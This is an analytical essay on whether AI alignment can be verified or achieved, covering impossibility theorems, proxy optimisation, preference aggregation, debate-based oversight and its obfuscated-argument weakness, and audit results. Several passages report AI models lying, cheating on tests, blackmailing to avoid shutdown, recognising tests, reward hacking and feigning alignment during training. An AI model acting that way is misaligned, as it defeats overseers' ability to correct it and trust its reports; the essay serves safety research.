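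This argument is sound only for checkers that look at a system's answers and never look inside it. But Agarwal defines a checker as something that receives the system itself, and anyone who can open this system and read "0.04" has completed the check. Large neural networks are far harder to read than a single number, but the theorem doesn't show that people can't learn to read them.

Agarwal also trained a small network and tried to certify that its output stayed above a safe level across a whole region of inputs. A fast and sound method certified up to 49% of the region. At 64% and above it was inconclusive, which doesn't mean the network was unsafe there. Slower, exact methods exist for networks of moderate size, and Agarwal recommends them for parts such as embedded controllers.

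High probability is often a more realistic goal than certainty. Suppose testers draw their tests at random from the situations a system will meet. If the system failed once in a million uses, its chance of passing all of three million tests would be (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 5%. Passing all three million is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is lower than one in a million. For equally good evidence of a failure rate below one in a billion, the system would have to pass three billion tests without a failure.

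The calculation fails if later situations differ from the tests, or if the system can recognise a test and behave differently. Agarwal adds that evaluators have no true measure of alignment and have to score systems on a substitute.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that practical testing can't get around his results either. He proves that for every schedule of tests fixed in advance, there is an evolving system that passes all of them while misbehaving somewhere else. The tests come first and the system second, just as there could be a student who has learned only the answers to a leaked exam paper. But if the examiners choose 20 questions at random after the studying is over, a student who knows half the syllabus has about one chance in a million of answering them all. The theorem is therefore a good argument against relying on a published benchmark, but a much weaker one against fresh, random tests.

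### Checking a finished system, or building one to be checkable

Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, but people have proved particular programs correct. For example, seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, which translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor, both have computer-checked proofs that they do what their specifications require. Their developers designed the software with the proof in mind and avoided code they couldn't reason about, so they didn't need a checker that works on arbitrary programs. The proofs still assume, for instance, that the hardware works.

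Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge such successes, including in train scheduling. They argue that the same techniques can't contain a superintelligence, because it would take the state of the world as input and need an unrestricted programming language. That is a reasonable objection to proving everything about a superintelligence, but a simple program that people understand can sometimes limit a complicated one that they don't.

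An insulin pump could use an AI system to recommend each dose, with a short, separate program that gives the AI one second to answer. If the answer is a number between 0 and 5 units, the pump delivers that dose, and otherwise it delivers nothing. A proof that the pump never delivers more than 5 units at a time takes only a few lines and doesn't depend on how the AI works. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be irreducibly unpredictable. The proof would hold even if that were true of the AI in the pump. But the specification only limits the size of each dose, and 5 units could kill a patient whose blood sugar is already low.

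Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply this approach to AI in general. They accept that no procedure can judge an arbitrary AI model, so they propose starting from a few parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This would still allow infinitely many different systems. They also want every system to be guaranteed to stop.

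If a system always stops, the question becomes decidable. When the system's input is L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2^L inputs and look at every output. This is possible only in principle, because checking every 1,000-bit input (about 125 characters of text) would take around 10^301 runs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter like the one in the pump. A "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. They say the main difficulty would then be defining the judge.

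They also warn that AI agents can undo the guarantee. A language model may stop after every answer, but a program that keeps calling it in a loop may never stop. A counter that ends the whole process after a fixed number of steps would solve this. They also suggest giving the system a goal that makes running for longer less and less rewarding. This is less secure because it works only if the system pursues the goal it was given, and ensuring that is the problem of inner alignment. A system can also do terrible things before it stops. Melo and colleagues say that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

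Gumbau Mezquita replies to them, agreeing that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But he says no procedure can settle whether a safety property holds for *all* finite systems, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. If a program stops, its whole run can be written out as a finite table. The statement "this is not a complete record of the program stopping" is therefore true of every finite table if and only if the program never stops. So a procedure that could decide what is true of every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

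A developer who builds one system doesn't need a certificate for all finite systems. Any limit on size also makes the question decidable again, because a computer with, say, a terabyte of memory has only finitely many possible states. Gumbau Mezquita has two better points. One is that even a single finite system can be far too large to search. Chess, for example, has around 10^44 positions. This is a strong objection to exhaustive search, but not to a proof like the pump's, which covers every dose without trying any of them.

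His other good point is about systems that improve themselves. The developers may not know which finite system they will have next, so they must check each new version. If a version starts work before they finish checking it, it runs unchecked until they do. They can prevent this by stopping the system during each check, but that could be expensive, and a company racing its competitors may be unwilling to wait.

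Caution has another drawback if the check is a classifier that sorts proposed changes into safe and unsafe. According to *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), if safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, keeping the total risk bounded can limit how many useful changes the classifier ever accepts. The result depends on how quickly the permitted risk shrinks from one change to the next. It applies to classifiers, so it doesn't rule out a check that requires a proof.

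Researchers have started to attach proofs to parts of systems that use language models. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes machine-checked certificates for individual steps. One certificate covers the conditions under which an agent may act. It handled unsafe actions inserted by the researchers better than a list of forbidden actions did, but it failed their strictest test. Another is always valid when its premise holds, but whether the premise holds depends on the length of the input. The researchers therefore support using it for one set of long texts but not for short adversarial queries. These certificates are useful, but they fall far short of proving that a whole system is aligned. Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that aims closer to such a proof, would also need an accurate model of the world.

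All these impossibility results concern the worst case. Their answers to the other questions differ:

| Source | What it covers | What it rules out | Could people build a checkable system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Every program and input | Perfectly separating harmful runs from harmless ones | Yes, for restricted programs; the authors doubt that this extends to superintelligence |
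| Yao, on checking | Every system of a given flexibility | A fast check at extremely low tolerances | Yes, if developers limit capability or find new designs |
| Agarwal | A broad class of networks, on every input | A fast check that never errs either way | Yes, for bounded parts and conditions |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Every program, or every finite system | A universal certificate, including one that lasts through any update | Yes, if developers give up some generality or speed |
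| Yampolskiy | Self-improving superintelligence | 100% safety | Yes, for simple programs; he expects only "safer" AI in the hardest case |

### When rare failures add up

If nobody can guarantee perfection, developers have to decide how rare failures must be. The answer depends partly on how often people use the system, as in Großmann's argument that rare failures add up. Suppose that a system fails once per million uses and that people use it a billion times a day. The expected number of failures is

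1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 per day.

Yao does a similar calculation for a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and gets one in a billion wrong. The system would make an error about every 11.6 days, and Yao counts each error as a catastrophe.

For most uses of AI that would be absurd. A thousand failures a day might mean a thousand recipes with too much salt. The risk of catastrophe depends on the share of failures that could each be catastrophic, which the calculation leaves out. If that share is one in a million, and failures are independent, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 per day. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%, which is intolerable. If the share is one in a billion, the chance is about 0.04% a year. If no single failure can be catastrophic, a thousand a day will cause a catastrophe only if they combine.

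Failures can combine if they are correlated. When they are independent, the daily number stays close to the average of 1,000 and practically never exceeds 1,200. Suppose instead that nothing fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and a million uses fail together on the remaining day. The average is still 1,000 a day, but a banking system that can correct a thousand wrong payments every day might not survive a million in one day. If the bad days come at random, the chance of at least one in a year is again about 31%.

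There are good reasons to expect AI failures to be correlated. Every copy of a model has the same faults, so an input that triggers a fault in one copy can trigger it in all. Agents can also lead each other astray, as when one agent in the attack on Hugging Face gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Großmann adds that a system that copies itself could spread a single failure widely, and that competition may gradually favour systems that perform well but are less aligned.

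Correlation also makes backups less useful. Suppose a dangerous plan goes ahead only if two checkers both miss the danger, and each misses one danger in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If the second checker is a copy of the first and sees the same information, both may miss close to one in a thousand. A developer would do better to use a second checker that works differently, or a person with the time and authority to reject the plan.

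## Test the argument that human values cannot be specified

A proof about safety checkers assumes that somebody can define "safe". An older argument for pessimism is that nobody can, because what people want is too complicated to put into a machine. It has three premises:

1. What people value is complex. It includes many things, and no short formula captures them all.
2. If a goal leaves out something people value, a system that pursues the goal hard enough will produce a bad outcome.
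3. Nobody can write down everything that people value.

If the second and third premises are true, every goal people write for a powerful system will lead to a bad outcome. The first premise mainly supports the third.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the argument with a story. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you use a wheelchair. But you have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until it gets the outcome you specified. It doesn't understand English, so you enter a photo of your mother and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each condition you add prevents one disaster but leaves others possible. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller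 than an entire human morality".

He grants that a description of human morality would have a finite length, but thinks it would be long. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that it could be shorter than people assume, because many values follow from others. Someone who wants to stay healthy and believes a flu vaccine will help will value being vaccinated. A system that knows the first value and understands medicine doesn't need to learn the second separately. Such reasoning shortens the description, but it has to start from some values, and it can't explain why a person values her health or her friends. The first premise therefore seems roughly right. It is also less worrying than it sounds, since children learn languages, which are complex too, without a complete written grammar.

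### When a score stops measuring what people want

The second premise is a strong form of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The measure is a proxy that people use because they can't measure what they really want.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only the first two, which are easier to measure. No amount can fall below zero, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The amounts below are invented but obey these rules.

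| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| As much as possible | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Designers who checked only the second row would see that both had risen and conclude that the proxy worked.

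Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed proxy that omits something people value will eventually push the true value below any level you name, if two conditions hold. The omitted thing must be able to get bad enough, and it must be impossible for anything people value to grow or shrink without limit while the true value stays up. In the table, nothing can fall below zero, so the final loss is only about 12%. A catastrophe requires something that can get much worse, such as people's well-being if the recommendations started a war.

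The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Designers who noticed diversity falling could add it to the score, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can leave people better off, at least in theory. But updating the proxy only works if people can notice the problem and intervene in time.

Including everything people value is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that runs a restaurant and, like its owners, cares about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. If it gives the wrong relative weight to the two, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In another example, a system controls two railway switches. It values three of the four possible settings correctly, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes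 two trains crash.

These examples show that a nearly correct goal *can* be catastrophic, but not that training is likely to produce such a goal. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point with a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned, but showing that it is dangerous would take a further argument.

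How harmful it is to optimise a proxy depends partly on how common its extreme errors are. Suppose a school admits only the top scorer among a million applicants. If a few applicants are exceptional and marking errors are small, the school will probably get an exceptional student, but if markers sometimes type an extra zero, it will probably get someone whose mark was mistyped. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies this mathematically and finds that strong optimisation stays useful when extreme quality is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

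Researchers have seen both of the worse patterns in language models. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the proxy score kept rising while the "true" score, which came from another model standing in for human judges, peaked and then fell. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so the training didn't help by the true measure, though it didn't make the model much worse either. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), total collapse is rare in such models, and the usual failure is that a model learns to look good to whoever evaluates it.

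So the second premise is too strong as a general law. It is most plausible when a system optimises a fixed goal very hard and nobody can correct it. Developers could also have the system optimise less hard. For instance, a "quantilizer" might pick at random from the top 10% of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If only a few high-scoring actions are extremely bad, it will rarely choose them.

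### Combining everybody's preferences

Perhaps nobody has to write values down, because a system could ask people what they prefer and combine the answers. Suppose three neighbours have to choose a use for an empty plot of land:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | playground | orchard | car park |
| Ben | orchard | car park | playground |
| Chloe | car park | playground | orchard |

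Ana and Chloe prefer the playground to the orchard. Ana and Ben prefer the orchard to the car park. But Ben and Chloe prefer the car park to the playground, so the majority's preferences go round in a circle. Whatever the neighbours build, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Arrow's theorem is that no rule can do this while meeting three further conditions:

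- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

The theorem applies only if the rule uses rankings alone and ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose the neighbours could also score the options from 0 to 10. Ana gives the playground 10, the orchard 9 and the car park 0. Ben gives the orchard 10, the car park 1 and the playground 0. Chloe gives the car park 10, the playground 6 and the orchard 0. The orchard wins with 19 points, against 16 for the playground and 11 for the car park. Adding the scores works only if a point means the same for all three neighbours, which is hard to establish.

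The theorem also assumes that the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings, but some disagreements involve only combinations that are easier to handle. For example, if three flatmates each want the thermostat as close as possible to their own favourite temperature, the middle favourite beats any other temperature in a majority vote.

Großmann cites work by Peter Eckersley that uses such results to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. That is a good reason to doubt anybody who claims to have found *the* correct combination of human values, but a weak reason to expect catastrophe, since nearly everybody wants to avoid one. If all three neighbours rank a toxic waste dump last, for example, Arrow's first condition requires the group to rank it last too.

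### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A system could also infer what people want from what they do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. This is difficult because people make mistakes, so the system has to infer their preferences and their mistakes at the same time.

Suppose Dan buys cake every afternoon and complains every evening about breaking his diet. Most people would conclude that he wants to be healthy but has weak self-control. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split such an explanation into a reward function, which is what Dan wants, and a planner, which is how he turns his wants into actions. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour Dan shows.

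Watching Dan for longer wouldn't help, because the proof works even for an observer who can already predict everything he does. Three strange explanations fit him perfectly:

- Dan wants nothing, and simply acts the way he does.
- Dan is perfectly rational, and at each moment he wants exactly what he does.
- Dan is perfectly irrational, and at each moment he does exactly what he least wants.

Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and show that preferring the simplest one doesn't help here. The strange explanations need little more than a description of Dan's behaviour. The sensible one probably needs much more, because it must also specify all his biases and how strong each one is. (For example, an irrelevant number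 that people have just seen can affect how much they are willing to pay, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.) Reversing both Dan's wants and his planner also leaves his behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether he wants to be healthy or ill.

This result depends on the observer having nothing to go on except behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong say the result is no reason for despair. People often agree about what someone wants, so they must share further assumptions, such as that a choice somebody calmly regrets was probably a mistake. A machine could use the same assumptions if people supplied them or it learned them from people.

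Not every such assumption is enough. Many people would rather have £100 today than £110 tomorrow, but would choose £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents who discount the future inconsistently like this. They found that one generally can't learn enough about such an agent's preferences from its behaviour to identify the best course of action for it.

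### What language models changed

According to Transformer, leading AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether anyone would ever get AI to understand human values. Many of the most impressive systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulations, where there was little to learn about people. Language models start by learning from vast amounts of human writing.

Writing is a kind of behaviour, so Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem still applies to it. But writing is full of people's opinions about what others wanted and where they went wrong. A model that learns to predict those opinions also picks up many of the assumptions people share. For example, if you ask a current chatbot how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire brigade.

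In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's researchers should conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought. By his account, they had expected two separate problems to be hard. The first was to produce an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the second was to make an AI care about what that function recommends. He claimed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had nearly solved the first problem, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He didn't claim that it had solved the second.

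Barnett's evidence included a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said MIRI had always been talking about getting something into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into the AI's predictions. On this view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the part of the system that chooses actions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't solve the main problem.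 In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay had never been about what an AI could understand.

Much of the debate that followed was about who had said what. Barnett seems to have the stronger case there, since Soares clearly did present a badly specified goal as a serious difficulty. But Barnett also wrote that MIRI's current arguments matter far more.

One commenter summarised Barnett's case as a very short program that asks GPT what is good and then does it. Another objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. A third answered that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system itself. That is a real advantage, but the model's rating of a plan is only a proxy for how good the plan is. If a powerful system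 searches for the plan with the highest rating, it may find a terrible one that the model rates highly by mistake. A judge as good as an ordinary person may be good enough for ordinary plans and still fail on the strange ones that such a search would turn up.

A year later, Barnett admitted that he had been careless with his language and restated his main point. He wrote that language models usually *do* what users mean, as well as understand it, whereas people around 2015 imagined a system that would rigidly pursue a flawed goal. This argument is stronger than the original because it is about actions. But MIRI's distinction still holds. For example, the agent that continued the attack on Hugging Face knew what people wanted and did something else.

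GPT-4's good judgement is strong evidence against the view that nobody could get a usable account of human values out of a machine before superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would follow such an account, because both sides expected one to understand people. Yudkowsky considered the central role of language models a small reason for hope, since people might be able to make systems think in readable sentences. He considered deep learning in general a much larger reason for pessimism, because its workings are so hard to understand.

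The third premise is therefore much weaker now. Perhaps nobody can write down everything people value, but developers can teach AI systems much of it by example.

### Whose values, and when

People still disagree about what to teach. Großmann gives an example from work on removing bias from language software, where researchers deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Most people would probably agree with both choices, but somebody had to decide which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning.

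Common training methods hide such choices. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), they treat people's preferences as uniform, unchanging and identical to their values. A smoker, for example, may prefer a cigarette but value giving up. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that misalignment arises when a system has a badly specified objective, or when the system and the people it works for have different information, and denies that alignment is a matter of finding the "correct" values.

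Values also change, and AI may help to change them. A companion app that people rate every month could earn better ratings by becoming a better companion, or by gradually making its users care less about their friends. Users changed in this way might sincerely approve of the result. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". It is a problem even for a system that matches people's current values perfectly, because the system helps to determine what those values will be. A developer could score the app by what users wanted before they started using it, but that would ignore users who had changed their minds for good reasons.

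As Großmann describes their 2025 work, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people hold different values and propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to deciding which process is fair.

Choosing a fair process is still a problem, but it may be easier than agreeing on values. Two children who both want the bigger slice of cake can agree that one will cut and the other will choose. People who disagree about abortion or taxes often accept the result of the same election. People can also repeat a fair process when their values change, though this protects them less if AI has already influenced those taking part. Arrow's theorem already limits existing legislatures and citizens' assemblies, so a process for AI can be worth having despite the same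 limits.

### Written principles and judgement

AI companies now write down principles and rely on models to interpret them. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares possible answers against written principles, and developers use its verdicts as training feedback. As Transformer points out, this depends on the model already understanding words such as "helpful" and "harmless". Anthropic calls its principles for Claude a constitution, and the version it published in January 2026 explains the reasons behind them and leaves most cases to Claude's judgement. It sets fixed prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties.

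OpenAI has moved in the same direction with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value, but OpenAI still sets boundaries that models may not cross.

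Both documents avoid the problem described in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* because they don't try to list every disaster in advance. They are a weaker answer to disagreement, because having a company write the principles itself is not a fair process unless the people affected have a real say.

Relying on judgement also makes a model harder to check. An auditor can easily tell whether a model has obeyed "never transfer more than £500 without approval". "Act with care" is more useful in situations nobody foresaw, but its meaning in practice depends on what the model learned in training and whether that carries over to new situations. Most of the specification is then inside the network, where people can't simply read it.

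## Test the argument that smarter systems cannot be overseen

If people can't read what a model has learned, they have to judge it by what it does. Many pessimists expect this to stop working once AI systems are much more capable than their overseers. Their case combines three arguments:

- The oversight argument is that people can't reliably check work they don't understand.
- The generalisation argument is that training rewards behaviour that overseers have checked, so it may produce systems that behave well only when somebody can check.
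- The first-critical-try argument is that when a powerful enough system first goes seriously wrong, nobody may be able to correct the error.

The case for catastrophe holds only if people can't follow what the system does, the system is dishonest, and they can't stop it after its first serious harm. A factory owner who can't follow a refinancing may still have a system that is honest whether or not he checks. If it isn't honest, he may still be able to switch it off after the first fraud.

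Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that people won't be able to check the most powerful systems. If they can't, there is a 40% chance that such a system does something terrible, and if it does, a 50% chance that nobody can reverse the damage. The chance of an irreversible disaster is then 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, or 14%. If somebody accepts the first two numbers but thinks people could nearly always recover, they might replace the 50% with 5%, which lowers the result to 1.4%.

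Each argument becomes easier to test when it is turned into a prediction:

| Argument | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | As tasks outgrow the overseers, their ratings of a model's work keep rising while its real quality stalls or falls | Overseers who reliably catch errors in work they could not have done themselves |
| Generalisation | Good behaviour in tests often fails to carry over to situations unlike the tests | Training on one kind of case that reliably improves behaviour in very different ones |
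| First critical try | Methods that worked on weaker systems fail on a much stronger one, and people can't recover | Methods that keep working as systems overtake people, or serious failures that people keep correcting in time |

### Work that overseers can't follow

Training a system against a weak judge can make it worse at the real task. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave an example from Go in an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026. If developers train a Go program only to beat one opponent of fixed strength, it soon learns moves that work only because that opponent is weak, and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a decent amateur player, also picked up bad habits from playing too many weak opponents.

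He was answering the fair objection that programs already play Go far better than people without causing a catastrophe. The rules of Go determine who has won, so developers can score a game correctly without understanding the moves, but no such rules determine whether a refinancing was wise. The oversight argument is therefore strongest for tasks that need judgement, and much weaker for tasks such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

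Someone who can't check a piece of work might ask the system to explain it, but a convincing explanation isn't always correct. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose the issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length. The experiments didn't test oversight, but an overseer who relies on a model's explanations is exposed to the same persuasive skill.

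Debate is a method of scalable oversight that is meant to use this skill against itself. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers reward the winner. Reed, who interviewed Irving, quotes his comparison with Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader could choose when to call a vote. Johnson would watch senators leave for a snack and call the vote when the numbers in the room favoured him. Irving says that if his opponents had had someone as skilled as Johnson, that person could have pointed out the trick and got the rule changed.

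Suppose an AI system defends the refinancing with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the owner has time to check only one step. If the opposing system can find the false step, it points the owner to that step, the owner checks it, and the argument loses. If neither system can find the false step, the opposing system can only guess, and the owner will check a sound step 999 times out of 1,000.

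Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. They discovered the problem when Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had human debaters argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several other flaws in the rules but couldn't fix this one. A dishonest debater could make a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could locate, challenge the honest debater to find it, and win. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that every method of scalable oversight could run into the same problem.

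Current experiments can't yet show how serious the problem will be. According to Irving, today's models lose accuracy after only a few turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate did little or nothing to improve on a single judge when used to check AI safety research. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though he still thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" when models become very superhuman.

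Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate would solve outer alignment if researchers could also solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, guarantee that the systems explore enough possibilities during training, and get good input from people. This list is useful because researchers can work on each item, but at least one remains unsolved.

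### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky first said he believed that neither today's institutions nor anything much like them could align a superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

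Irving is still worried about the problem. In the June interview he said that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years and that development should already have slowed down. He expects AI companies to rely on training models to have good character, scalable oversight and close monitoring. He thinks the combination could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He also said that nobody can yet prove scalable oversight would work, even in a simplified mathematical model of superintelligence.

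His hope depends on what happens when models start to supervise their own training. If a model is close enough to good at that point, it may reward good behaviour in its successor, which may then be better still. Otherwise, it may reward small cheats, and each successor may cheat more. Irving calls the good outcome a "basin of attraction", like a valley that a ball rolls into from anywhere on the surrounding slopes. Nobody knows how wide the valley is or whether today's models are on its slopes, and some training methods may not have a valley.

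Yudkowsky's statement was about institutions as well as techniques. A company might have a safe method but choose a faster one, and Irving accepts that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive. So even completely solving the problem of obfuscated arguments might not settle their disagreement.

### Leike's evidence from checkable models

The best evidence for optimism comes from models whose work people can still read. In early 2025, Leike was worried because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and some of the resulting models lied, cheated on programming tests or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about it at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says the memo "didn't age well".

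He relies mainly on automated auditing, which works like this:

1. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate. For example, the model under test might be a shopping assistant on the dark web, or might face shutdown unless it harms someone.
2. The auditing model acts out the scenario and tries to get the other model to misbehave.
3. A third model reads the record and judges how badly the model behaved.

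By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models Anthropic released in May. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved over roughly the same period, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

Simple remedies also worked surprisingly well against "agentic misalignment", the term researchers use for cases such as the blackmail, where an AI agent acts against the people it works for. Anthropic added some example answers, training exercises and artificial data for the model that assigns rewards. In its tests, agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

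One worry is that the models behaved well because they had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition inside Opus 4.5, found a set of training data that was causing much of it, and removed the data. The final model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. If the good behaviour had depended mainly on recognising tests, one would expect it to get worse. Leike concludes that awareness of tests had some effect, but a minor one compared with the overall progress, and adds that he can't speak for other companies' models.

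Leike found no comparable progress on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which need judgement and have no clear answer. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of these and doesn't really know why it failed. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has answers don't benefit from reasoning. This matters because the most important decisions of an AI system that runs a company would be of this kind. (Leike hopes that AI researchers, once they are as good as people, will help to solve the problem.)

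His results are strong evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning must make models steadily less aligned. They are weaker evidence about the oversight argument, because an audit can detect only misbehaviour that the auditing model provokes and the judging model recognises.

### Hubinger's harder versions

Hubinger had published a gloomier assessment two months earlier. He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers have met only the easy versions of the problems. In early 2024, he had given a talk about three ways in which inner alignment could fail, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

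| Threat | How it would arise | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Learning to predict text produces a system with bad goals of its own | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Misaligned personas | Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character that the model can play | 10–15% | Only the easy version has appeared |
| Long tasks | Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent that seeks power and resources | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

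He lowered the first estimate because models trained only to predict text have remained predictors, even as developers have made them much larger. That is good news, but it concerns the threat that worried him least. If the three threats are independent, the 2024 figures give a 32–43% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Lowering the first estimate from 5–10% to 1–5%, with the others unchanged, reduces that chance only to 29–39%.

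Developers have already seen misaligned personas, but Hubinger says these have been easy to catch so far because the models wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved openly in staged scenarios. He expects this to change as models improve. A weak model can imitate a cunning superintelligence only badly, so it scores poorly and training favours other characters, such as the AI villains of fiction. A more capable model can imitate a superintelligence well enough to score highly, so training may start to favour that character, which could be good or bad. A bad one would be much better at hiding its misalignment than a villain who blackmails people.

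The argument about long tasks goes further. A system that has learned the wrong long-term goals from running a business has a reason to behave well during training, because otherwise developers would change those goals. Once it behaves well consistently, it scores as well as an honest system. Training based only on results then has nothing to correct, so the system can stay misaligned indefinitely.

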